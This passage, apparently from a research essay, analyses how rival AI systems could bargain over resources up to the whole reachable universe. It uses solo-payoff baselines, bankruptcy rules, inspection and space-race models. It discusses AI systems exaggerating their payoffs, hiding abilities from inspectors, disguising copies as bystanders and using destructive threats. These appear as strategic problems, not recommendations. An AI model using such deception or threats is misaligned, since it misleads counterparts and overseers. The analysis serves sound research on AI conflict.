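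The parties could choose a date, keep history as it was until then, and, for each party, remove the other from that point on. The earlier the date, the more of the harm and help between them this would undo. In the training example, A would want a date before B's developer collected A's outputs, and B would want a later one.

A more detailed causal model would not settle the matter. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, hitting the fence left Bob better off. But Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him, and in a model that includes this option, hitting the fence left him worse off. Beckers and colleagues do not choose between the models, but argue that people need an explicit model even to debate the question. A and B could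 likewise agree on everything that has happened and still disagree about what B's developer would have done without A.

### A third rival

Suppose three equal AI systems, A, B and C, share 90 units, 30 each. If B alone were absent, A and C would share the total and A would have 45. If B and C were both absent, A would have all 90. Removing either rival would therefore give A 15 more units, while removing both would give it 60 more. A could claim a solo payoff of 45 or 90, but if all three systems made the same claim, the total would exceed the 90 units available.

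The figure of 45 also assumes that A and C would share peacefully. If we remove only B, the two remaining parties might fight, so we again have to choose an equilibrium. If we remove everyone except A, we again have a planning problem. Diffractor has a similar difficulty working out what a team of several parties could get, because the answer depends on whether the outsiders fight one another or form their own teams.

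Removing only one party can also hide a harm. In Hubin and Lambeth's example, a cruel slave-owner's slaves would otherwise have had a crueller master. Similarly, suppose B destroys a power plant worth 20 to A, and C would have destroyed it a day later if B had not. If we remove only B, A still loses the plant, so A's solo payoff does not reflect the damage. The same is true if we remove only C, because B still destroys the plant.

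Philosophers have tried to handle such cases by considering several causes together. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, discuss two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot would have been fatal. The victim would have been no better off if only one of them had not fired. One account holds that a group of events harms someone if she would have been better off had none of them occurred, and no smaller group within it meets the same condition. The second requirement excludes irrelevant events, such as the song of a nearby blackbird, from the group containing the two shots.

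If we apply this test to the presence of rivals, it picks out B and C together in the case of the power plant. It doesn't pick out the pair in the case of the 90 units. Removing B alone already makes A better off, so B and C are not the smallest group that meets the condition, and the test doesn't account for what A would have without both. A version by the philosopher Neil Feit, which takes the size of the harm into account, does pick out the pair, because A would gain the full 60 only if both were gone.

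Carlson and colleagues reject Feit's version because of a case about painkillers. A man takes two pills for a terrible headache. Together they cure it but give him heartburn, while either pill alone would have cured it without the heartburn. He would have been better off skipping one pill, but worse off skipping both. Feit's account implies that the two pills together both harmed and benefited him overall, which Carlson and colleagues consider impossible.

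Rivals can have the same relationship. Suppose B and C each protect A from an asteroid but interfere with each other. A has 30 with both present, 40 with one, and 10 with neither. A's fallback is 40 if it bargains with B or C separately, because we remove only that rival, and 10 if we remove both.

Beckers and colleagues handle backup causes differently. They consider Batman, who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. To test whether the heart attack harmed him, they ask what would have happened without it if the cannonball still had not killed him. He would have lived, so the heart attack did harm him. Applied to the power plant, this test removes B but holds C to its actual behaviour of not attacking, so A keeps the plant. The test is good for showing that B is to blame, but it is less suitable for computing a solo payoff, because A could not have kept the plant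 with C still around.

Petersson objects to grouping causes. He argues in *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* that harming someone requires making a difference for the worse, and that the groups picked out in these cases make no such difference. The bargainers can set a fallback without settling this dispute about harm. The simplest rule is to remove all the other bargainers at once and leave everyone else in place. A's solo payoff would then be 90 if C is one of the bargainers, and 45 if C is an outsider who would share with A.

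This rule requires a way to count the bargainers. Suppose C is a copy of B with the same goal. If B and C count as one party, A would have 90 without them. If they count separately and only B is bargaining, A would have 45. Software is easy to copy, so B could lower A's fallback by presenting part of itself as a bystander. The bargain is about whose goals to serve, which is a reason to count parties by their goals rather than by the number of running programs. Two copies that both want more living creatures would then be one party, while two that each want to keep themselves running would be separate parties, even if their code is identical.

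### Preferences about the other party

A's utility function may refer to B, which makes it harder to say what a world without B is worth to A. Suppose A's utility is its output plus its lead over B in output, and A would produce 50 alone. If an absent B counts as having produced nothing, A's solo payoff is 100. If we leave out the lead because there is nobody to be ahead of, the payoff is 50.

Isolating B doesn't remove such preferences. Hubin and Lambeth imagine two Crusoes, one energetic and one lazy, who never learn of each other's existence but are as competitive as the two farmers in the valley. When the energetic one works hard, the lazy one ends up with an outcome he ranks below being alone, even though nothing passes between their islands.

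Preferences about the other party's existence can also affect the split in odd ways. Suppose A and B would each get 40 alone and can produce 100 together, and A also values B's existence at 10. A gets this benefit under any agreement but not in a world without B, so it counts as part of the surplus, which rises from 20 to 30. If they split the surplus equally, each gets 55. Ten of A's 55 comes from B's existence, so A receives only 45 of the 100 they produce. If A instead values B's existence at -10, the surplus falls to 10 and each gets 45, which requires A to receive 55 of the 100. The absence baseline therefore gives A less of the output when it has goodwill toward B and more when it is hostile, even if A did not adopt either attitude to influence the bargain.

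The parties could agree to ignore preferences of this kind, as Gauthier did. But such preferences may be hard to separate from the rest of a system's goals. B might object to A's machines because they displace living creatures or because it dislikes A, and its behaviour could look the same either way.

### Misreported payoffs

A party's share rises by half of any increase in its fallback. If A reports a solo payoff of 50 when the true figure is 40, and B believes it, A gains 5 at B's expense. B has the same incentive. If both exaggerate by 10, the gains cancel. If both exaggerate by 15, their reported solo payoffs add up to 110, more than the 100 they can produce together, and they may wrongly conclude that they have nothing to gain from an agreement.

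Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, study bargainers who know how much there is to divide but not each other's outside options, meaning what each would get without a deal. Each can veto any agreement that gives it less than its outside option, and nobody subsidises the bargain. Compte and Jehiel show that some inefficiency is inevitable as long as the private information is dispersed. This result doesn't apply directly to solo payoffs, because A can't walk away to a world without B. Exaggerating a solo payoff may therefore be safer than exaggerating an outside option, since a party may have to live on its outside option if the talks fail, but A's claim about how well it would do without B will never be tested.

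More elaborate bargaining procedures may not help. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) asks whether any efficient set of rules for negotiating over several assets would give parties with private information reasons to take part and to reveal what they know, without money from outside. If there is none, no bargaining procedure can guarantee efficiency under those conditions, however many rounds it has. A and B would then need some way to check each other's claims.

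### What inspection could verify

AI systems might be able to inspect each other more closely than people can. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* considers agents that can read one another's source code and so verify how they make decisions. But its main result assumes that each agent already knows how much the others value every outcome, and reading the code might not reveal this. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned parameters, and its goals may not be readable from them.

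The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, discusses a related problem in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off. Existing results assume that each agent can verify exactly how another's commitment would have responded to different commitments. The group wants to find out whether agents can manage with less, for example by checking only that a developer has changed an AI's goals in a particular way. Verifying a solo payoff would require more, because the payoff depends on what the AI would do throughout an alternative history.

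Inspectors could count chips, measure energy supplies and test A's skills. A wants to look capable because that raises its fallback, and it can't fake an ability in a well-designed test. B could accept whatever A demonstrates and ignore the rest of its claims. But the test might also show B how to defeat A in a fight, so A might hide an ability and accept a lower fallback.

Tests of skill would not reveal what A wants. Suppose A could gather 40 units of energy alone but has a use for only 30. If it falsely claims to value all 40, its calculated solo payoff rises by 10 and its share by 5. A test would not expose the false claim, because A can gather all 40 units.

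Honest parties can still disagree about a solo payoff, because it is an average that depends on someone's probabilities. Suppose A would get 100 alone if an untried reactor design works, and 20 if it does not. If A thinks the chance of success is 50%, it calculates a solo payoff of 60. If B thinks the chance is 10%, it calculates 28 for A. This difference changes A's share by 16. An inspector might confirm that A believes its estimate, but that would not show whose estimate is right. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that even very capable agents may start from different beliefs or reason differently with limited computing power.

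Even an accurate inspection may also come too late if A and B have already calculated their own solo payoffs and committed to demands based on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify that the other has done the same.

### Calculation and convention

Once the parties have agreed on a causal model and A's utility function, they can calculate A's solo payoff, though the calculation may be very large. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes a simulated environment in which researchers can find out what would have happened without an AI by copying the starting state and running the copy forward. Because the environment is chaotic, the outcomes vary and researchers have to run it many times, which takes a lot of computation. A and B can't copy the real world, so they would need a simplified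 model. An error of 10 in either solo payoff would move the split by 5, just as a lie of the same size would.

Agreeing on the model and the utility function is harder. A's goals, abilities and beliefs are private information, though inspection may reveal some of it. The meaning of removal, the date of the absence and the treatment of third parties are conventions, which inspection cannot settle. Beckers and colleagues show how much a convention can matter. They judge harm partly by a default level of well-being, so a customer who decides not to tip a waiter harms him where tips are customary, as in the United States, but not where nobody expects a tip, even though the choice has the same effect on his income.

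In the example of B trained on A's outputs, the choice between "vanishes now" and "never existed" changed A's share by as much as 17.5. A would have had to exaggerate its solo payoff by 35 to gain that much. Each party can work out which conventions favour it, so they may have to bargain over the conventions too, and that bargain would need its own disagreement point.

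## When two rivals would each take the whole reachable universe

In most of the examples so far, A's and B's solo payoffs added up to no more than the 100 they could produce together. This no longer holds when they bargain over everything either could ever use.

The reachable universe is the matter and energy that probes launched from here could ever reach. It is finite because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch them. It probably includes billions of galaxies, but its exact size doesn't affect the bargain, since we can choose units that make the total 100. If A would use all 100 units in a world without B, and B would use all 100 in a world without A, their solo payoffs add up to 200, which is more than any agreement can provide.

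### Why no agreement beats having no rival

Suppose that removing B leaves A with every option it had before, including the use of whatever B held. Suppose also that A values neither B nor anything that only B can supply. Then no agreement can give A more than its solo payoff.

To prove this, take any agreement between A and B, and let x be its value to A. Without B, A would still have all the resources their joint plan uses, and could do B's part of the work itself, leaving out anything included only for B's sake. This solo plan would be worth at least x to A, so A's solo payoff, sA, is at least x. The same is true if the agreement chooses between several plans by tossing a coin, because the average value of the plans can't be higher than the value of the best one.

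If the same conditions hold for B, no agreement gives B more than sB. If the two are also rivals, neither can get its full solo payoff without using something the other needs for its own. They then can't both get their solo payoffs, so (sA, sB) lies outside the feasible set.

Nash's rule gives no solution in this case. Gerber (2005), in *Reference functions and solutions to bargaining problems with and without claims*, allows the parties to measure gains from any reference point, even one they can't reach. But the Nash solution exists only if some feasible outcome gives every party more than the reference point does, and here none does. The formula picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, so applying it anyway would favour destroying everything. If each rival's solo payoff is 100, an even split leaves both 50 short, and the product of −50 and −50 is 2,500. If they destroy everything,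 each is 100 short and the product is 10,000.

Gauthier's minimax relative concession also fails. It starts from the most that A could claim while leaving B with its fallback. If B's fallback is 100, A can claim at most 0, which is less than A's own fallback, so A's "relative concession" rises as its share rises. If running two systems instead of one uses up even one unit, no agreement leaves B with 100, and A has no maximum claim.

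The parties still have good reason to agree, since neither can get its solo payoff by walking away. Gerber describes an ordinary disagreement point as an outcome that any party can enforce by itself, but A can't enforce a world without B unless it destroys B.

The proof assumes that A may use everything B leaves behind, so it doesn't apply when removing B means putting it behind a wall. Each party then has only the resources on its own side, and the two sides together contain no more than 100 units. Fallbacks under the non-interference baseline are also feasible, because they describe a single world in which both parties exist. If A would peacefully settle 70 units and B the other 30, the fallbacks are (70, 30). With linear utility there is no surplus left to divide, so the bargain leaves each party with what it would have settled anyway.

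Under a stricter kind of non-interference, each party would use only what it already holds. Critch suggests a fallback like this for parties with strong boundaries, who can disengage and apply their resources inside them. If A and B hold 1 unit each and leave the other 98 alone, those 98 become the surplus, and each party ends up with 50. A's share is therefore 70 if a peaceful fallback includes settling unclaimed space, and 50 if it doesn't.

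### Diminishing returns and different wants

The failure doesn't depend on linear utility. Suppose each party's utility is ten times the square root of the number of units it gets, so that all 100 units are still worth 100. An even split gives each party 70.7. That is well above the average of 50 each would get from tossing a coin for everything (the random-dictator point), but 29.3 below what either would get alone. The gap shrinks if returns diminish faster. If utility grows with the logarithm of one plus the number of units, again scaled so that everything is worth 100, half the universe is worth about 85.

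Treutlein finds larger gains from trade with logarithmic returns than with square-root returns, for the same reason. His agents live in parts of a large universe that can't affect one another, and trade can leave them better off than they would be alone. For example, suppose A and B each have 50 units in separate places, and each cares about what happens in both. From each place, an agent gets the square root of the units used there for its goal. If A devotes all its units to its own goal and B devotes none to A's, A gets about 7.1. If both split their units evenly between the two goals, A gets 5 from each place, or 10 in total. A gains from B's existence because B controls resources that A could never have reached. Two systems that launch their probes from the same planet can reach the same resources, so neither gains from the other's existence in this way.

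The gap also narrows when the parties want different things. Suppose half of the units are cold planets, which suit A's computers, and half are warm ones, which suit B's living creatures. Each unit of the preferred kind is worth 1.8 to a party and each unit of the other kind is worth 0.2, so the whole universe is still worth 100 to each. If A takes all the cold planets and B all the warm ones, each gets 90. Both could get their solo payoffs only if neither had any use for the other's kind of planet, in which case they would have nothing to bargain over.

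A value handshake might do better still by finding something that serves both goals. For example, A and B could fill the universe with living creatures that prove theorems. If each unit spent this way is worth 0.8 to each of them, both get 80, compared with 50 from dividing the planets when both want the same ones. But 80 is still less than the 100 each would get with the universe to itself. A could have made such creatures alone, but it would have preferred machines that only did mathematics.

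### What a rival would have to add

A can do better with B than alone only if B contributes something A could not have supplied itself. This could be labour, knowledge, or a part in a project neither could carry out alone. It could also be something A values only because it comes from B, such as a proof found by an independent mind.

If A and B want the same resources, they can both match their solo payoffs only if cooperation makes 100 units as useful as 200. This holds whatever the shape of their utility functions, even with diminishing returns, because each party still needs the equivalent of 100 units to be as well off as it would be alone. In the example with two kinds of planet, cooperation would have to make resources go only a ninth further, which would raise each party's 90 to 100. With the theorem-proving creatures, it would have to make them go a quarter further.

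Gauthier could assume such a surplus because he was writing about people, whose labour is usually scarce. Somebody alone on a large island can farm only a small part of it, so she gains little from having the rest to herself. Suppose she and another farmer could each produce 10 alone, but 30 together by specialising. Each could then get 15, which is 50% more than they would get alone. If the island had only enough land to feed one person, Gauthier's baseline would have the same problem that the absence baseline has with galaxies.

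A system that can copy itself and build its own machines needs much less labour from others. In the long run its growth depends on matter and energy, and a rival uses up both. A rival's knowledge may not help it much either. Suppose B has a probe design that A would need years to work out, and A would lose access to 5 of the 100 units in the meantime, leaving it a solo payoff of 95. If B depends on A's knowledge to the same extent, the solo payoffs add up to 190, still far more than the 100 units available.

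The absence baseline may therefore work for small bargains but fail for large ones. Two systems negotiating over next year's electricity might each depend on power plants and chip factories that only the other can run. Their solo payoffs for that year could be low, leaving a surplus to divide. If the same systems bargained over the distant future, each might expect to replace everything the other supplies, and then no deal could be better for either than having the universe to itself.

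### Solo payoffs as claims on an estate

One way to keep using the solo payoffs is to treat them as claims on an estate too small to meet them all, instead of as fallbacks. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, credit a 1982 paper by O'Neill as the seminal work on such problems. The standard example is a man who dies owing more than he leaves, so someone has to decide how to divide the shortfall among his creditors.

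Suppose A would use all 100 units if it were alone, while B, which has slower probes, would get only 60 if it were alone. Their claims add up to 160, so the shortfall is 60. If each bears half, A gets 70 and B gets 30. If each instead receives the same fraction of its claim, as is common in modern bankruptcy law, A gets 62.5 and B gets 37.5.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) discusses an older method. In the Talmud, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the ruling gives the first person three quarters and the second one quarter. The second person concedes half the garment by claiming only half, so they split only the other half equally. By the same method, B concedes 40 units and A concedes none. They split the remaining 60 equally, and the result is again 70/30.

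The contested-garment rule always agrees with equal losses when neither claim exceeds the estate. Let V be the estate and sA and sB the claims. A concedes V − sA and B concedes V − sB, which leaves sA + sB − V in dispute. This is exactly the shortfall. A receives what B concedes plus half of the disputed amount:

(V − sB) + (sA + sB − V) / 2 = sA − (sA + sB − V) / 2

The right-hand side is A's claim minus half the shortfall, which is what A would get if both rivals lost equally. Both sides simplify to (V + sA − sB)/2, the formula for Nash's solution with transferable utility and solo payoffs as the fallbacks. The formula still gives an answer when the surplus is negative, but it then splits a loss equally instead of a gain, and Nash's argument about the product of gains no longer supports it.

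The two methods give different results when a claim is larger than the estate. This could happen if A and B had fought before negotiating and destroyed 40 of the 100 units, or if A exaggerated its claim. The table compares the two methods with the proportional rule and with equal awards, which gives everyone the same amount, capped at their claim. Aumann and Maschler report that most major codifiers of Jewish law, including Maimonides, adopted equal awards for bankruptcy.

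| Estate and claims (A, B) | Equal losses | Contested garment | Proportional | Equal awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units; 100 and 60 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 62.5/37.5 | 50/50 |
| 60 units; 100 and 60 | 50/10 | 30/30 | 37.5/22.5 | 30/30 |
| 100 units; 140 and 60 | 90/10 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 50/50 |

Under the contested-garment rule, A gains nothing by raising its claim from 100 to 140. Aumann and Maschler say that one might well ignore any part of a claim above the whole estate, since nobody can get more than there is. Unlike equal losses, the rule limits how much A can gain by lying about its solo payoff, though A could still profit from exaggerating up to 100.

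If each party alone would take the whole reachable universe, all four rules split it 50/50. The choice of rule matters only when the parties' solo payoffs differ, in which case the stronger party would prefer the equal-losses rule and the weaker party the equal-awards rule.

Aumann and Maschler extend the garment rule to larger groups. In a Talmudic passage, creditors owed 100, 200 and 300 receive 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200. Aumann and Maschler show that any two of these creditors split their combined award as the garment rule would, and that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division with this property. Under this rule, three AI systems that each claim all 100 units would get a third each. But if one of them is a copy of another with the same goal, that goal gets two thirds of the universe. An ordinary creditor can't double his money by splitting in two, because he also has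 to split his claim. A solo payoff doesn't split this way, since each copy could have taken everything. The parties would again have to count goals instead of programs.

### Whether a solo payoff is a claim

Unlike a creditor, who has a claim because he lent money, A bases its claim only on what it would have done if B did not exist, and B might see no reason to honour it. Gerber assumes that claims are credible or verifiable and that everyone agrees a fair solution should take them into account. But a solo payoff is hard to verify, and B would also have to agree that a fair solution should take it into account.

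Aumann and Maschler discuss a related doubt. Some authorities held that the garment ruling has no bearing on bankruptcy, because the two people holding the garment can't both be right, whereas a dead man's debts may all be valid. Aumann and Maschler don't see why this would rule out an equal division of whatever is in dispute. A and B fall between the two cases. Each may be telling the truth about what it would get alone, but each claim describes a world without the other rival, and at most one of those worlds could exist.

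The best argument for counting solo payoffs anyway may be that they measure what each party gives up because the other exists, so a division with equal losses splits the burden of coexistence evenly. But comparing losses requires a common unit. A and B can use energy if they are dividing identical units of it, but if their resources differ in kind, they have to compare losses in utility, and their utility scales are unrelated.

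With the square-root utilities from earlier, A's claim to 100 units has a utility of 100 and B's claim to 60 units has a utility of about 77.5. Equal losses of utility would give A about 65.7 units and B about 34.3. Doubling every number on B's scale doesn't change what B wants, but it raises B's share to about 42.7 units. The proportional rule gives A 62.5 units and B 37.5 on either scale. Likewise, Gerber's general version of the equal-loss rule requires comparisons between people's utilities, while her versions of the Nash and proportional rules don't.

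### The disagreement point returns

Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, extend the proportional rule from fixed estates to bargains in general. Their model has a feasible set, a disagreement point inside it and a claims point outside it (Lombardi and Yoshihara 2008, *Alternative Characterizations of the Proportional Solution for Nonconvex Bargaining Problems with Claims*). The solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the claims point, so each party moves the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its claim.

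This solution is close to Gauthier's division rule, but it uses each party's claim instead of the most that party could get in an agreement. The two solutions are the same if both fallbacks are 0 and each party's solo payoff is the most that any agreement could give it. Solo payoffs therefore work better in Gauthier's rule as maximum claims than as the starting point he wanted.

But the parties still need a starting point, and Chun and Thomson's model takes it as given. Suppose A claims 100 and its rival claims 60. If the fallbacks are (0, 0), A gets 62.5. If A acquires the weapon from the first example, the fallbacks become (−10, −60), and the line from that point to the claims point leaves the feasible set at about (71.3, 28.7). A gains 8.8 from the weapon, compared with 25 under Nash's rule, so the claims weaken the threat but don't remove it.

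One response is to derive the starting point from the claims. Gerber (1997), in *An Extension of the Raiffa-Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems with Claims*, holds that the players' claims define a natural status quo. Her 2005 paper describes an adjusted threat point, at which each party gets whatever is left after everyone else receives their full claims, or its ordinary fallback if that is larger.

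Suppose A claims all of 100 units and B claims 60. Meeting B's claim in full would leave 40 for A, and meeting A's would leave nothing for B, so the adjusted starting point is (40, 0). Dividing the other 60 equally gives A 70 and B 30, the same as the contested-garment rule. A's weapon now makes no difference, because B's starting payoff stays at 0 even if its ordinary fallback falls to −60.

The protection is incomplete. If B could get 10 without an agreement, its starting payoff would be 10, and A could bring it back down to 0 by threatening to destroy what B has. A party that expects to do well in a fight also keeps its advantage. Suppose both parties claim all 100 units, so satisfying either claim in full would leave nothing for the other. If a fight would leave A with 55 and B with 10, and we treat these as their ordinary fallbacks, the adjusted starting point is (55, 10). Splitting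 the remaining 35 equally gives A 72.5 and B 27.5. If the parties ignored what each could win by fighting, they would split the universe 50/50.

The rivals could ignore what each expects to get from a fight and divide the universe by their claims alone. Bankruptcy works this way because a court divides the estate, so no creditor can get more by fighting the others. Without a court, rival A would have to accept 50 even though it expects 55 from a fight.

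### How people bargain over claims they cannot all meet

Infeasible claims are common in ordinary negotiations. Chun and Thomson, quoted by Gächter and Riedl, describe labour and management bargaining after their industry has declined and the firm can no longer honour all its earlier commitments. Gächter and Riedl add the example of the talks at United Airlines in 2002 and 2003, which led to temporary pay cuts of 29% for pilots and 9% for the lower-paid flight attendants.

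Gächter and Riedl tested how much such claims matter in an experiment with 90 students in Vienna. Each pair of students played the heads of two departments in an imaginary firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points. Both took a general-knowledge quiz. The better performer earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. Each pair then rolled two dice, with a 1/12 chance of receiving their claims in full. Otherwise the budget fell to 2,050, and they had 15 minutes to agree on a division by exchanging offers over a computer network. If they failed to agree, they earned nothing from the bargaining.

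Before the talks, each student said privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average they thought the winner of the quiz should get 62.8% of the reduced budget. Winners gave an average of 64.0% and losers 61.6%, so the losers largely accepted that they should get less. The most common answer was two thirds, in proportion to the claims.

In the agreements, winners got 60.5% on average, and the most common division again gave them about two thirds. Only 11% of agreements were equal splits, although Gächter and Riedl report that almost everyone splits equally in similar experiments without claims. Equal losses and the contested-garment rule would both have given the winner 1,440 points, or 70.2%. On average, then, people favoured the larger claim less than all of these rules except equal awards would.

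Claims also gave the students grounds to disagree about what was fair. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares that the two students considered fair for themselves added up to more than the budget. Among pairs that reached an agreement, those with conflicting views took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for those with compatible views.

Some of this could apply to AI systems. Gächter and Riedl point out that their bargaining game has many equilibria and that claims can help people settle on one. A and B would also need a way to settle on one, even if neither felt any obligation to the other. But the students had earned their claims in a quiz, and each had some chance of being paid in full. A solo payoff is not earned, and neither system could receive it in full, so it may not influence the bargaining as much.

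The experiment also left out threats, the problem that no-interaction baselines are meant to solve. Both students got 0 from the bargaining if they failed to agree, and an experimenter checked their messages for threats.

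## How much prior power each baseline carries into the bargain

A bargain without threats can still favour the stronger party. Taking weapons out of the bargain removes one of five kinds of prior power, the capacity to harm, but can leave the other four: productive capacity, a head start, present holdings and gains from past predation. For example, A may be better than B at turning energy into proofs, may have begun expanding earlier, may hold more of the solar system, or may still have what it once took from B.

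### What one more unit is worth

When A and B divide a fixed total V, A receives (V + dA − dB)/2, where dA and dB are their fallback payoffs. Any kind of power that raises A's fallback by 1 or lowers B's by 1 therefore gives A an extra half unit, and one that does both gives A a whole unit.

If A has one more unit of capacity to harm, it could destroy one more of B's units without losing anything itself. If A has one more unit of productive capacity, it could make one more unit on its own from the same materials. In the other three cases, A has a unit that would otherwise be B's, because A will reach it sooner, already holds it, or stole it.

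| One more unit of | Threat point | Absence baseline | Non-interference baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Productive capacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head start | 1 | Almost 0 if B is patient | 1 under first possession, 0 under equal division |
| Present holdings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gains from past predation | 1 | 0 if B could recover the unit, 0.5 if A has used it up | 1 if the baseline starts today, 0 if it starts before the theft |

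The threat-point column assumes that each party could defend what it holds, while the absence column assumes that each party vanishes today and leaves its holdings behind.

An extra unit of productive capacity gains A half a unit under every baseline, but only because V, the total the two can produce together, stays fixed. If the extra unit also raises V by 1, A gains the whole unit and B loses nothing. This is one reason to treat productive capacity differently from a weapon, which adds nothing to V.

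Present holdings make no difference under the absence baseline. Each party could use a plot of land if the other were absent, whoever holds it now, so moving the border between them changes neither solo payoff. The same is true of stolen goods that B could recover if A vanished. If A has turned them into something B can't use, B's solo payoff is one unit lower, unless the parties date A's absence from before the theft.

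The start date matters under the non-interference baseline too. If the parties stop taking from each other only from today, the thief keeps what it has. An earlier start date means working out what would have happened without the theft, and the stolen resources may have grown since. Suppose A stole one unit from B, doubled it three times and now has eight. Returning what A took would give B one unit, but undoing the theft would give B all eight if B would have invested the unit equally well.

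The non-interference baseline also needs a separate rule for unclaimed resources. It settles what happens to B's own land, but not who gets a star that neither party holds, because whichever party arrives first obstructs the other.

### First possession

Under one familiar rule, each party keeps whatever it reaches first. Suppose A and B send out probes in every direction from the same place. If the probes travel at the same speed and A launches even one second earlier, A gets everything, because its probes always stay ahead.

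Now suppose that B starts δ years later but travels faster. After t years, A has covered a distance of vA·t and B has covered vB·(t − δ). Setting these equal gives the distance at which B catches up:

r = vA·vB·δ / (vB − vA)

If A travels at 0.50c (half the speed of light) and B starts a year later at 0.51c, B overtakes A at 0.50 × 0.51 / 0.01, or 25.5 light years. A keeps everything within that radius and B takes the rest. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the radius of the region we could still affect at about 16.5 billion light years, so A's share is negligible.

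The calculation ignores the expansion of space, which hardly matters over 25 light years. It also assumes that B's probes can cross A's territory. If A can stop them, it has B surrounded and keeps everything.

A's fallback can jump from almost everything to almost nothing because of a tiny difference in speed. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) finds that over a billion light years, if probes already travel close to the speed of light, a gain of about a billionth of that speed is worth waiting a year for. It also finds that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins the whole race, because it can send the same probes to the same places with more energy behind them. If the weaker group concentrates on a few targets, the stronger one can do the same. The stronger group loses this advantage only when both reach a speed limit, set for example by collisions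 with dust.

Resources close to home can also make up for a slow start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can manage only 0.55c and would need 361 years if it also left immediately. But if the rival gathers resources nearby first, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins the race if it gathers for between about 7 and 40 years. A modest advantage of almost any kind may therefore be enough to win everything under first possession.

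First possession may also depend on threats. Sandberg assumes that nobody will invade claimed territory, partly because the owner could destroy the resources before an invader got them. The non-interference baseline should exclude such a threat. He adds that the threat may not deter an invader with goals other than resources. B might be such an invader, because it objects to A's machines and would gain from stopping them even if it captured nothing.

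### Other rules for unclaimed space

The parties could instead divide unclaimed space equally. If 100 units are unclaimed, each party's fallback is 50 units, no matter who launched first. A winner-take-all lottery with equal odds also gives each party 50 units on average.

These two rules are equivalent only if both parties have linear utility. Suppose the universe contains 100 units, A's utility is linear, and B's is ten times the square root of the number of units it gets, so each values the whole universe at 100. If equal division is the fallback, they have nothing to bargain over. If the lottery is the fallback, B would accept as few as 25 certain units to avoid the gamble. Nash's rule then gives A about 63 units and B about 37, so the lottery favours the party that minds risk less.

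Locke's condition that people leave "enough and as good" for others points to equal shares when the supply is fixed. Lehning quotes Gauthier accepting that if all goods were in fixed supply, each person should take only an equal share. Gauthier didn't apply this to land, because he thought private ownership could leave everyone better off. Lehning replies that the supply of land is generally fixed too, so Gauthier should have sided with the philosopher Hillel Steiner, who holds that people own themselves and are entitled to equal initial shares of natural resources. The supply of galaxies in the reachable universe is even more clearly fixed, since nothing A does can add to it.

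Gauthier's own condition for exclusive possession gives more to whoever moves first. A may take what it likes as long as B is no worse off than under common use. If racing and duplicated effort would leave each party with only 30 under common use, A may take 70 and leave B with 30.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised a similar condition of Nozick's, and Lehning applies the criticism to Gauthier. The criticism is that continued common use is only one alternative to A's taking the land. A and B might instead own it jointly, so that neither could use it without the other's consent. B could then veto A's plans, and the fallbacks would be (0, 0).

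| Rule for 100 unclaimed units | Fallbacks (A, B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| First possession, equal speeds, A ahead | (100, 0) | 100 |
| Gauthier's condition, common use worth 30 each | (70, 30) | 70 |
| Equal division, or "enough and as good" | (50, 50) | 50 |
| Lottery, both utilities linear | (50, 50) | 50 |
| Joint ownership, both utilities linear | (0, 0) | 50 |

Gauthier defended the first mover by comparing it to the winner of a race, who does not take advantage of the other runners as long as they benefit from taking part. Lehning doubts that the comparison fits the division of natural resources, where the parties have very unequal abilities. It fits even less well when two AI systems race at equal speeds and the loser gets nothing. The loser has not benefited from taking part, so by Gauthier's own standard the winner may have taken advantage of it.

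### Existing boundaries

Critch proposes looking for the fallback in existing boundaries. He defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a fence, a firewall or a national border. He first asks whether each party has a strong physical boundary. If not, he asks whether a social convention protects one. If there is no convention, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew what position each would be in. If any answer is yes, each party can fall back on what lies inside its own boundary.

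This could work for two countries, but AI systems that share infrastructure may not have clear physical boundaries. Suppose A and B run in the same data centre and share its power supply, cooling and network, and perhaps use the same chips at different times. Access controls keep them apart, but the operator can change those. The learned parameters that make up each system are files, which anyone with access can copy or delete.

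Conventions such as contracts and property law protect data centres on behalf of the companies that own them. If A and B belong to different companies with separate data centres, each might fall back on its owner's chips. If they belong to the same company, there may be no convention about which chips are A's. The parties would then have to work out what they would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance, and they might disagree about how much the veil should hide.

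Existing boundaries also preserve the results of earlier conflicts. Critch describes wars as largely about violations of existing boundaries and what new ones will follow. If A conquered some of B's territory before the talks, that territory is now inside A's boundary. Weapons can also matter because whether B's wall counts as strong depends on what A can fire at it.

In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the parties could hold a series of bargains. If one fails and the conflict escalates, they bargain again from tighter and less comfortable boundaries. This may describe real conflicts well, but it gives a party that expects to do better after escalation a reason to let earlier talks fail. The parties would also still need one of the rules for unclaimed space, since nobody's boundary encloses the distant galaxies yet.

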